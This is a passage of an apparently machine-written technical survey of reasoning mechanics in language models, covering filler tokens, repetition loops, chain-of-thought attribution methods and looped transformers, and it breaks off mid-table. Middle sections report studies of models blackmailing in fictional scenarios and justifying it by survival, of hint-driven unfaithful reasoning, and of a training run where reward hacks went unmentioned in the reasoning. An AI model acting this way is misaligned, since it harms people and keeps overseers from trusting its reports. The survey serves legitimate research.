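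Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on the cached keys and values at the dots by copying them from one question to another. Both questions required adding the same number to a recalled fact, but the facts differed. Copying raised the source question's answer from 96th to 11th among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer outright in 13 per cent of cases. In a test with two recalled numbers, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93 per cent of the effect of copying all the filler, while the other 41 positions had little effect. The text was the same before and after each change, so the model must have been using results stored in the cache.

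Adding filler dots doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps, however many there are. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that filler adds "width and not depth", because its content is fixed in advance and the extra work all fits in one forward pass over a longer text. This holds even if the model writes the dots itself. It makes a separate pass for each dot, but the dot would have been there whatever the pass computed, so it carries no intermediate result back to the first layer. Brauer and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 improved from 28.7 to 39.2 per cent on small systems of equations when it wrote 25 dots itself.

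These equations do involve several dependent steps. To answer "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?", for example, the model has to find 102, 81 and 243 before it reaches 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions from 31 to 61 per cent. This is compatible with the limit, because the chain is short enough to fit in the model's 60 or so layers, and the extra positions may just make the computation more reliable. The lens results are consistent with this explanation. With filler, the intermediate values appeared at the same relative depths as without it, but spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues made this comparison by eye and on one task, so it is only suggestive.

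Some of filler's benefit may not come from calculation. Baherwani and colleagues prevented Qwen3-235B's filler from attending to anything before it, including the question. On multiplication without worked examples, the model still did better than with no filler. The filler tokens couldn't have been used to work on the question, so they may have helped by changing the positions of later tokens or the distribution of attention. Filler can also lower accuracy. Lists of animals or colours reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90 per cent to nearly zero, largely because the model stopped giving short answers.

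### When the text starts to repeat

Feeding each token back into the model also lets a mistake reinforce itself. If a model repeats a sentence, the repetition becomes part of the input, which can make another more likely. Induction heads probably add to this, because they copy whatever followed the same words earlier in the text.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, studied this in models that write long reasoning before they answer. They collected 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell into loops on 62 per cent of them, compared with 5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Loops were much rarer on ordinary competition maths.

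Some models repeated digits and others repeated whole statements. Digit loops were about as common in Qwen3-14B (22 per cent) as in its base version (21 per cent), which had no reasoning training. Statement loops rose from 0.2 per cent in the base version to 5.4 per cent in Qwen3-14B, so they seem more closely related to the way reasoning models write.

A statement loop usually began when the model could not solve the problem but kept trying. It started more and more sentences with words such as "But" or "Wait", and it attended unusually strongly to earlier uses of those words. Duan and colleagues averaged the final-layer vectors in each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups by similarity. The model was already cycling through the same few groups before any text repeated. This suggests that the reasoning became circular before the wording did, though the groups are only a rough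 measure of meaning because final-layer vectors also reflect which word comes next.

Once the wording repeated too, the model became almost certain of each next token. Its activations at the same word in successive rounds became nearly identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1, even though the cache was still growing. Most of its attention went to the sink at the start of the text and to the most recent tokens, which were now all repetition, so it had little to draw on that could break the pattern.

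Choosing tokens more randomly made loops less common but did not eliminate them, and it can make careful calculation less accurate. Duan and colleagues instead monitored the model's activations for the change that comes before a statement loop, and predicted many loops before the text began to repeat.

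## Tracing causes across a written chain of thought

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) followed a model as it worked out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first arrived at 20 by counting four bits for each of the five digits, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In its 13th sentence, the model started converting the number to decimal instead. It got 419,430, calculated that this takes 19 bits, identified the conflict with its earlier result, rechecked its work and answered 19.

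A circuit for the last token would probably show attention heads copying "19" from an earlier sentence. That circuit would be correct but would leave out the decision at sentence 13, more than 50 sentences earlier. The model's answers to such problems averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Each token has its own forward pass, so a researcher could draw thousands of circuits for one answer without knowing which of them mattered.

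The model might also never have written sentence 13. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten maths problems that the model solved in 25 to 75 per cent of attempts. The weights and the question stayed the same across attempts at each problem, so the difference between success and failure came from the random choice of tokens, each of which affects everything the model writes afterwards.

### A hundred continuations per sentence

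Rerunning a model from different points in its reasoning can show which sentences most affect its final answer. Bogdan and colleagues did this with DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem. They had the model write 100 continuations (rollouts) from just before a given sentence and 100 from just after it, then compared the final answers.

Often the model simply wrote S again in slightly different words, which says little about what would happen without it. The researchers therefore counted only the continuations whose replacement sentence had a different meaning, according to a separate model that compares sentences. The counterfactual importance of S is:

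importance(S) = sum over answers a of p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a when a different sentence replaces S, and q(a) is the share when S is kept. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Suppose that 90 per cent of continuations reach 19 and 10 per cent reach 20 when S is kept, but 40 per cent reach 19 and 60 per cent reach 20 when it is replaced. The importance of S is then 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75.

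Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked from an earlier step, were the most important. Calculations were less important, although they made up a third of all sentences. An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, ranked calculations highest. But the plan may already determine the calculations that follow it. The older test also missed the role of sentence 13, because a model interrupted just after planning to convert a number can't yet give the result.

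The same continuations show how one sentence affects another. In a problem about the digits in a book's page numbers, the model wrote that the difference between two counts was 89. That sentence made the model 24 percentage points more likely to write that the difference seemed large. That remark in turn made it 32 points more likely to announce a full recheck, though it still got the problem wrong.

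Resampling takes a lot of compute, and the estimates become unreliable when few of the replacements differ in meaning from the original. It also measures a sentence's total effect, including its influence through later sentences.

### What later sentences attend to

Bogdan and colleagues also used attention patterns to look for important sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention that every sentence received from later ones, leaving out pairs of sentences fewer than four apart. Most heads spread their attention fairly evenly, but some concentrated it on a few sentences. The researchers call these receiver heads and identify them by kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. A sentence's receiver-head score is the average attention it gets from the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis.

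Plans, expressions of doubt and checks had the highest scores, while calculations had low ones. The receiver heads also tended to focus on the same sentences, but their average correlation of 0.60 was only moderately above the 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. A sentence's position in the text also affects its score.

Receiver heads seem to be more important than average, but no small group of them is essential. The intact model solved 64 per cent of 32 maths problems. Removing 512 receiver heads, more than a quarter of all the heads in the model, reduced accuracy to 28 per cent, while removing as many other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37 per cent. With 256 heads removed, accuracy was 49 per cent for receiver heads and 53 per cent for other heads. Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference.

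### Blocking attention to a sentence

The third method keeps the original text but blocks attention from all later tokens to one sentence, in every head of every layer. Bogdan and colleagues measured how much this changed the model's prediction at each later token, using the logarithm of the KL divergence, and averaged the result over each later sentence. This method should isolate direct links between sentences better than resampling, which lets the rest of the text change.

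In the hexadecimal problem, blocking sentence 12, where the model decided to recheck its answer of 20, had a large effect on sentence 43, which noted the conflict with 19. Sentence 43 had a similar link to sentence 65, where the model returned to the conflict. Sentence 12 also had a direct link to sentence 66, which explained that leading zeros don't count. Together, the three methods give a plausible account of how the model corrected itself.

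Across all the problems, the methods' results match better for kinds of sentences than for individual ones. Plans and doubts score above calculations with both resampling and receiver heads, though checks score high with receiver heads and fairly low with resampling. The rank correlation between receiver-head scores and resampling effects was only 0.22. Between attention blocking and resampling it was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, because the methods measure different things and resampling is noisy. Even so, two researchers using different methods on the same text could easily get different lists of key sentences.

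### Why handwritten edits have less effect

Researchers have often tested written reasoning by changing a sentence by hand and letting the model continue. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared handwritten edits with sentences the model produced itself in *Thought Branches*. They used fictional scenarios in which models sometimes blackmail someone or threaten to expose private information. At chosen points in the reasoning, they inserted a sentence that might discourage this, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern.

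Some of the sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model or from a different run of the same one. The researchers compared these with resampled sentences, which they got by having the model generate many possible next sentences at that point and picking ones with the intended meaning. The handwritten and transplanted sentences mostly had almost no effect on how often the model went ahead. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour.

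The text alone determines what the model computes next, so a handwritten sentence would have the same effect as a sampled one with the same words. The difference must come from how well the sentence fits its context. Many of the outside sentences fitted badly, and they either had no effect on what the model wrote next or were soon overridden by it. In the blackmail scenario, 25 per cent of handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text just after them, against 11 per cent of resampled ones. But the two kinds changed the immediate plan about equally often (65 and 67 per cent), so much of the difference must have arisen later, as the model returned to its original line of reasoning.

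If a researcher deletes a plan from the text, the model may also write it again later. The plan then looks unimportant because the outcome hasn't changed. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the deleted content stayed out of the text. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this takes, and they measured importance using only continuations in which the content never came back.

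Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were easy to remove, usually within one to four attempts, and the rate of blackmail barely changed without them. Plans had a larger effect. All kinds of sentences had looked about equally important before the researchers accounted for removed content reappearing later in the chain of thought. They conclude that the statements about survival were probably rationalisations. This is convincing for the written statements, but the model could still have a tendency towards self-preservation that affects its plans without appearing in the text.

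### Keeping the text fixed

Resampling a long answer can take thousands of complete continuations. AttriCoT, which Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced, needs only about one forward pass per sentence. It deletes one sentence at a time from the question or the reasoning, leaves everything else as it was, and measures how likely the model is to write each later sentence. It then fits a linear model:

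log-probability of sentence t = constant + sum over earlier sentences i of score(i, t) × present(i)

present(i) is 1 if sentence i is in the text and 0 otherwise, and the log-probability is an average per token. If deleting sentence 4 lowers the average log-probability of sentence 9 from −0.2 to −1.4, the score from sentence 4 to sentence 9 is 1.2.

Wei and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-ranked sentences, up to a fifth of those before the target, and measuring how far the target's log-probability fell. AttriCoT did better than Bogdan and colleagues' attention blocking in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but the test favours AttriCoT because the method itself uses the same deletions and the same measure. A comparison with a version that needs less computation, because it changes attention weights in only one layer, is more informative. On primary-school maths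 problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, this version scored 107 even with the best layer they found, while AttriCoT scored 231.

The scores also suggest that models rely heavily on the question at the start, less as the reasoning develops, and more again somewhere past the middle. Wei and colleagues think the later rise comes from models checking a tentative answer against the question, but they haven't tested this.

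Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, concentrates on moments when the text could have gone another way. DRTC selects eight positions, or pivots, where the model is unsure of the next token or where its predictions change sharply. It divides the reasoning into chunks of 16 tokens and, at one pivot at a time, blocks attention to one earlier chunk in all layers. A chunk's score adds up the effects at all the pivots:

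DRTC(i) = sum over pivots k of u(k) × w(i, k) × δ(i, k)

The weight u(k) is larger for pivots with more uncertainty or change. The weight w(i, k) lies between 0 and 1, and is larger if blocking chunk i makes the model's preferred token at that pivot less likely. The last term, δ, measures how the chunk shifts the prediction along the direction from the predictions at the first pivot to those at the last. A positive score means the chunk shifted the model's predictions in the direction they actually moved.

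In tests of four small reasoning models on 24 maths problems, the most influential 5 per cent of chunks accounted for 23 to 28 per cent of the total influence. In a larger test on one model, blocking had a stronger effect at the pivots than at matched random positions in 355 of 500 problems. This may be partly because DRTC picks pivots where the model's prediction is uncertain, and an uncertain prediction is probably easier to shift. DRTC also misses indirect influence, because information from a blocked chunk can still reach the pivot through a later sentence that has absorbed it.

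| Method | What the researcher changes | Later text | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | replaces a sentence with a different one from the model | written anew | change in final answers |
| Receiver heads | nothing | original | attention from later sentences |
| Attention blocking | hides a sentence from all later tokens | original | change in later predictions |
| AttriCoT | deletes a sentence | original | drop in the probability of later sentences |
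| DRTC | hides a chunk from one uncertain position | original | shift towards or away from the course taken |

The methods that keep the original text can underestimate a sentence's importance because the later text that depends on it is still there. If the model has written "419,430" several times, deleting the first mention may have little effect, even though the later mentions would not exist without it.

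### Attribution graphs for each step

None of these methods shows how the model computed a particular step. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested whether wrong steps differ internally from correct ones. They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built an attribution graph for every step in its written solutions. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), reduces each graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly they influence the output and how densely they are connected. A classifier trained on labelled examples then uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

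Zhao and colleagues compared CRV with methods that use the model's output probabilities or its raw activations. The table gives the chance that each method rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Task | CRV | Best other method | CRV trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.62 at best |
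| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.70 at best |
| Maths word problems | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 at best |

CRV did best on all three tasks, but it isn't accurate enough to use as a checker. To catch 95 per cent of the errors in word problems, it would also have to flag 80 per cent of the correct steps. It transferred poorly between tasks, which Zhao and colleagues take to mean that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways. The classifier may also have learned peculiarities of each dataset.

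The shape of the graph mattered least, although they describe the signs of error as structural. On arithmetic, leaving out the measures of connectivity lowered the score only from 0.92 to 0.91, while leaving out the measures of feature activity and influence lowered it to 0.88. A simple probe on the model's averaged activations scored just 0.54, so breaking the computation into features seems to reveal something that is hard to detect in raw activations.

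The graphs can also help locate the cause of an error. When the model evaluated 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 to get 98. CRV flagged the second step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When the researchers set this feature to zero and reran the model from that point, it added 14 and 7 instead and reached the correct answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These interventions show that particular features can cause particular mistakes, but two examples can't show how often such repairs would work. Llama 3.1 is also not a reasoning model. The researchers chose it because long reasoning with frequent changes of direction would have been harder to analyse.

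### Whether the text is the computation

The written steps can omit or misstate the computation behind an answer. The text determines the model's state, but it needn't give the reasons for what comes next, and the filler-token experiments found intermediate results that never appeared in the text. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which models given a wrong hint wrote elaborate false justifications for it. They also cite evidence that reasoning may be more faithful on harder tasks.

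Macar and colleagues tested how a hint affects a model's reasoning when the reasoning doesn't mention it. They gave DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a note that a professor favoured a particular option, which was always wrong. They found 40 questions where the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that option. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

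They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first few sentences of this reasoning and let it continue 100 times. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the hinted option. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. When the question included a hint, the model wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often.

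So the written steps helped cause the answer, even though they left out an important reason for it. They look like an ordinary argument with no obvious flaw, and the model apparently didn't detect one either, since it rarely backtracked immediately when it was given the text without the hint. The researchers selected cases where the hint worked and the model didn't mention it, so the experiment doesn't show how common such cases are.

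Macar and colleagues found a similar effect when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. They kept each CV the same but changed the name to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. The model almost never mentioned gender or ethnicity in its reasoning, but the name affected which considerations it wrote down. Some of these, such as a remark that the applicant was overqualified, strongly affected the decision.

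### Shortcuts that disappeared from the text

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a training run in which the feedback covered the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Google looked for reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of these shortcuts left unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

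Words associated with reward hacking appeared 61 per cent less often in the reasoning over the run, while signs of it in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Someone who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the model was cheating less.

The figures come from one small run that was not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the feedback no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacks in the first run.

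## Models that run the same layers more than once

A transformer can send a result from the top of the network back to the bottom by writing a token. A looped transformer can also do this before it predicts anything, by running the same layers again on the vectors they just produced. The extra passes make the network deeper without adding weights, but each one takes computation that might be more useful in a larger ordinary model.

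### Opening layers, a shared block and closing layers

Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers. Two opening layers turn the token embeddings into a vector e at each position. A block of four layers then runs T times, and two closing layers turn the result into next-token probabilities:

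e = opening(tokens)

s(0) = random numbers

s(r) = block(s(r−1), e), for r = 1 to T

probabilities = closing(s(T))

With T = 32, the model applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in a row, more than GPT-3's 96. Geiping and colleagues loop only the middle layers because, in ordinary transformers, the first and last layers do specialised work while the middle layers are largely interchangeable.

The block receives e again on every pass. The model joins e and s end to end and multiplies them by a learned matrix, which returns the vector to its usual length. To see why this helps, suppose that s and e are single numbers and the block simply averages them. If e is 8 and s starts at 0, the first three passes give 4, 6 and 7. If s starts at 20, they give 14, 11 and 9.5. Both sequences approach 8, the value that came from the prompt. If the block instead halved s on each pass without receiving e again,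 s would approach 0 whatever the prompt was. Geiping and colleagues compare their design to gradient descent, which also has to use the data at every step.

During training, the researchers randomly drew T, the number of passes through the repeated layers, with an average of 32. Most draws were below the average, but a few were far above it. Users can therefore choose T when they run the finished model, for example 8, 32 or 64. To save memory, the researchers calculated gradients through only the last few passes. The opening layers still learned from every training step, because their output enters every pass, including the last few.

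The best loop count, T, depends on the task. At four increasing loop counts, Huginn scored 43, 59, 65 and 65 per cent on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations. More loops help with maths and programming problems, according to Raschka.

The number of passes can also depend on the input. In *Universal Transformers* (2018), a small trained function gives each position a halting probability after every pass, and the model stops updating a position once its probabilities add up to more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a position with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gets three passes, while a position with a first probability of 0.95 gets only one. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) instead trains a router, which in one version assigns each token one, two or three passes at the start. Huginn's stopping rule needs no training. It stops when two successive passes give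 nearly the same next-token probabilities, as measured by the KL divergence.

Such rules don't always reduce computation. As Raschka points out, ByteDance's Ouro has a learned exit gate, but the released code runs all four passes before selecting which one to use.

### What a second pass costs

Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs all 22 of its layers twice, has a simpler design with no separate opening or closing layers.

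| | 22 layers, run once | 22 layers, run twice | 44 different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of layer weights to store | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Layers applied per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| Sets of keys and values cached per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |

Looping halves the number of layer weights compared with a 44-layer model, but doesn't reduce the figures in the other two rows. Training also takes about as much compute, because the gradients have to go back through all 44 layer applications.

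The KV cache doesn't shrink, because the same weights produce different keys and values from different inputs. On the first pass, layer 1 reads the plain embedding of "Paris". On the second, it reads a vector that 22 layers have added information to, perhaps including "France". The model has to keep both sets of keys and values, because later tokens use the first set on their first pass and the second set on their second. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the model's technical report, describes a version that shared one cache between the passes. This halved the cache, but the model consistently gained less from looping, so the developers kept the full cache.

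The second pass also takes memory while the model reads the prompt. In *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, Halloran (2026) argues that this pass doubles the peak memory for attention. On a Mac with 32 gigabytes, the longest prompt that worked in his tests was 4,096 tokens. Feeding the prompt in chunks of 256 tokens raised the limit to 11,231 but slowed reading. Halloran didn't measure an ordinary model for comparison, and chunking would save memory in one too.

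The developers chose two passes because additional passes improved the model only marginally and made training slower and less stable. Training with the loop from the start also worked significantly better than adding it to a finished model.

It is hard to tell how much the loop contributed to the final model, because the developers also changed the training data. The base version scored 92.7 per cent on primary-school maths, up from 85.9 for its predecessor, and 63.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test that requires a lot of knowledge, up from 47.6. *Beyond Parameters* (2025), which Raschka summarises, found that looping improved multi-step maths but hardly changed how much information a model could memorise, so the new data may explain much of the gain on MMLU-Pro.

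### From one layer to 20 billion parameters

The Universal Transformer repeated a single layer. Later models repeat all or part of a stack of layers, and the largest use fewer passes than Huginn did.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Layers and passes | Layers applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer | 2018 | several small models | 1 layer, fixed or variable passes | varies |
| Huginn | 2025 | 3.5 billion | 2 opening, 4 run about 32 times, 2 closing | about 132 |
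| Ouro | 2025 | 2.6 billion | 48 run 4 times | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 2026 | 4 billion, 3 billion without embeddings | 22 run twice | 44 |
| Loopie | 2026 | 20 billion, 2 billion active | 27 run twice | 54 |

Ouro also has a version with 1.4 billion parameters, and Loopie has one with 6 billion. Loopie is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP with many smaller ones and uses only a few of them for each token. The parameters it uses for one token are called its active parameters.

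Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), who present Loopie in *Loop the Loopies!*, also changed the order of the passes. Nanbeige runs all its layers in order before starting again at layer 1. Loopie runs layer 1 twice, then layer 2 twice, and so on. In a test on the 6-billion-parameter version, this order did slightly worse at first but overtook the usual one after about 1.2 trillion training tokens. Gao and colleagues suggest that doing the same job twice in a row is easier for a layer than doing it at two distant depths. With 48 layers and the usual order, layer 3 would have to work as both the third step and the fifty-first.

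However, Loopie's order loses one advantage of looping, which is that earlier layers can use results from later ones. If the name "John Lennon" first appears in layer 20 of Nanbeige, layer 5 can use it on the second pass to look up his wife. In Loopie, layer 5 has finished both of its passes before layer 20 begins, so it can't use the name. The eight benchmarks in the comparison consisted mostly of questions about knowledge and common sense, which may rarely require an earlier layer to use a later layer's result.

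### Looping at equal compute

A looped model usually beats an ordinary model with the same number of stored parameters, but it also uses more computation. Gao and colleagues argue that Ouro, which has 2.6 billion parameters and makes four passes, should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters. By the same reasoning, they compare Huginn with a model of 112 billion parameters. That estimate is too high, because only half of Huginn's layers repeat. Geiping and colleagues estimate that Huginn uses about as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

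Gao and colleagues started from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters and 48 layers. Loopie stores fewer layers, which leaves more memory free during training, so each machine can process twice as much text at once and runs more efficiently. They used the time this saved to make Loopie wider. They trained both models on 800 billion tokens. Loopie was behind at first, but it passed the ordinary model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead.

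The two models took about the same time per training step, but Loopie did roughly 1.42 times as much calculation in its layers. The result therefore shows that looping can make better use of the same hardware, but not that a looped model learns more from the same number of operations.

*SMELT* (2026) tests whether looping saves compute by comparing looped and unlooped mixture-of-experts models with closely matched operations per token, total parameters and KV cache. The looped models run the middle half of their layers twice. To offset the second pass, the researchers made these models narrower, then added experts to restore the parameter count. From curves fitted to results for models with up to 54 billion parameters outside the embeddings, they estimate that looping saves between 6.8 and 18.0 per cent of the compute needed to reach a given prediction error. The advantage was largest on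 code. The gain is modest, but this is the best evidence that looping is worth the compute it uses.

More passes seem to help some tasks more than others. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), a model with 1.3 billion parameters ran its layers four or five times and matched an ordinary model more than twice its size on reasoning tests, but it was still behind overall. Both had the same training compute, so the looped model saw only about half as many tokens, and it had fewer parameters to store what it learned from them.

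*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) covers seven ways of looping in models with 70 to 500 million parameters. Each additional pass helped less, and very many passes made the models worse. This pattern was clearest in the two smallest sizes, which ran up to 32 passes.

Without measures to stabilise it, a model can get worse after far fewer passes. In *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), a model with about 100 million parameters had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 26.26 with one pass and 27.61 with three. Its predictions were slightly worse despite three times the computation in its layers. Huginn could use far more passes, but it was designed for them, with extra rescaling steps as well as the repeated input and random loop counts.

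There is no single number of passes at which looping stops being useful. Le and colleagues did not rank the designs in their survey because the experiments differ too much. In 2026, large models trained on a fixed budget usually use two passes. Gao and colleagues found that the benefit per pass was largest at two passes, but say that more may suit cases where compute at answering time is cheap.

### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

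A looped transformer finishes all its passes at one position before it produces a token. Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, instead sends information back to the first layer at the next position.

For a few steps, Coconut uses the final vector itself as the next input, where ordinary generation would use the embedding of the chosen token:

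ordinary input(t+1) = embedding(chosen token)

Coconut input(t+1) = final vector(t)

After a few of these continuous thoughts, the model goes back to writing words. The vector can carry far more information than a token, and it doesn't force the model to commit to one word. Training starts with written solutions and gradually replaces their steps with continuous thoughts.

Both designs lengthen the chain of dependent steps. A 32-layer model with six continuous thoughts can apply 7 × 32 = 224 layers in a row by the time it starts its answer. Running the same 32 layers seven times at one position gives the same depth, but a model with a fixed loop count has to run all seven loops at every token, including easy ones. Continuous thoughts add computation only where the model uses them. But they have to be computed one after another even during training, whereas a looped model can process all the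 positions in a training text in parallel on each pass.

The full-bandwidth transformer lies between ordinary generation and Coconut because it blends the final vector from the previous step with the embedding of the chosen token. Raschka reports that it shortened a 1-billion-parameter base model's written reasoning on maths problems without lowering accuracy. The reasoning was no longer shorter after the model was trained to follow instructions.

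### Looping compared with written reasoning

Methods that replace written reasoning steps with vectors had mostly done worse than written reasoning in models with more than a billion parameters, and the gap grew with model size. In 2026, a looped model with 3 billion parameters matched written reasoning. It reasons in a set of extra positions and runs its layers over them several times, processing all the positions in parallel on each pass. It was trained to predict a token of a correct written solution at each of these positions.

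The looped model matched written reasoning, and its reasoning phase was 2.5 times faster than writing the steps as compact mathematical expressions and 6.9 times faster than writing them as ordinary sentences. It needed both the loop and the training on written steps. Applying the model's own unembedding to the vectors after the last pass recovered the correct steps, and sometimes valid alternatives.

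This is a good result for looping, but it doesn't make written reasoning unnecessary. The model needed written solutions to learn from, and at 3 billion parameters it is small for 2026. Some versions of Ouro and Loopie combine looping with long written reasoning, so the loop gives them more computation before each token they write.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Several OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Kahn (2026) later wrote in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that the method applies to only part of the network.

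One of them was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who gave the most specific public information about the model's depth. In a statement that Raschka quotes, he said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki doesn't mention looping in it, and Raschka notes that an ordinary model with twice as many layers as GPT-4 would also fit this description. Raschka still thinks Astra is highly likely to be looped, but he thinks better training and data explain most of its improvement.

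Pachocki's statement limits Astra's total depth but leaves the number of passes largely open. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's layer count, but if it was 100, Astra could have up to 200 layer applications. It could reach 200 with 50 layers that run four times, 100 that run twice, or 90 of which 10 in the middle run 12 times and the other 80 run once (120 + 80 = 200). Outsiders have guessed three or four passes, assuming that Astra's stack is somewhat shallower than GPT-4's.

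Kahn also wrote that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, whereas SMELT's figure is 6.8 to 18.0 per cent. Kahn may have confused computation with stored parameters, which looping can reduce much more. Looped models can also write intermediate reasoning, although Kahn's description suggests that they write only a final answer. Astra still writes such reasoning, but OpenAI hides most of it from users.

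OpenAI has since published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 10 November 2026), which reports that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) still described Astra as only "reportedly" a looped transformer.

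## What happens to the hidden state as the layers repeat

If we start with 0 and repeatedly halve the number and add 3, we get 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63, moving closer to 6 each time. Six is the fixed point of this operation, the one value it leaves unchanged, because halving 6 and adding 3 gives 6 again.

A looped transformer repeatedly updates the vector at each token position by applying the same layers. If the vector approaches a fixed point, further loops change it little, and attention patterns barely differ from one late loop to the next. If the vector keeps changing, extra loops can spoil a good prediction.

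### Why a repeated update settles

Without the nonlinear parts of the layers, one pass through the looped block is:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e

Here x(t) is the state after t passes, e is the vector computed from the prompt, and A and B are matrices. In the example, A is 0.5 and B e is 3. A fixed point x* satisfies x* = A x* + B e, and subtracting this from the update gives:

x(t+1) − x* = A (x(t) − x*)

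Each pass therefore multiplies the remaining distance by A. A matrix can shrink some directions and stretch others, by factors called eigenvalues. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among them. If it is below one, the distance shrinks towards zero from any starting point. With eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.2, about 35 per cent of the distance in the first direction remains after ten passes, and almost none in the second. If the spectral radius is above one, the distance grows in at least one direction. If it is exactly one, the state may never settle. For example, adding 3 without halving gives 3, 6, 9 and so on.

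The fixed point is x* = (I − A)⁻¹ B e, which depends on the prompt through e. If the model received the prompt only at the start, there would be no B e term, and with a spectral radius below one the state would converge to zero for every prompt.

Real loops are nonlinear, but they have a similar problem. Labovich (2026) proved in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that without re-injected input, a loop has only isolated fixed points for almost all choices of weights. The prompt can then determine which of these points the loop reaches, but it can't shift the point even slightly. If the point attracts nearby states, the starting state's influence on the result fades exponentially as the loop repeats, so training gets little signal about which point to reach. When small models were trained on running sums of 32 bits and tested on 512 bits, every version without re-injection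 scored zero.

### Three models settle and one drifts

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether trained language models reach fixed points. They ran four models for 128 loops on 256 primary-school maths problems from the GSM8K test set, each followed by its solution. For every layer l and loop r, they measured how far the state was from where it ended up:

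distance(l, r) = ‖h(l, r) − h(l, 128)‖

The models were Huginn, Ouro, a one-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one, and a model from *Parcae* (2026). *Parcae* keeps the spectral radius of A below one by design so that the state can't grow without limit.

| Model | Loops in training | Prompt re-injected | Over 128 loops | Spectral radius of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
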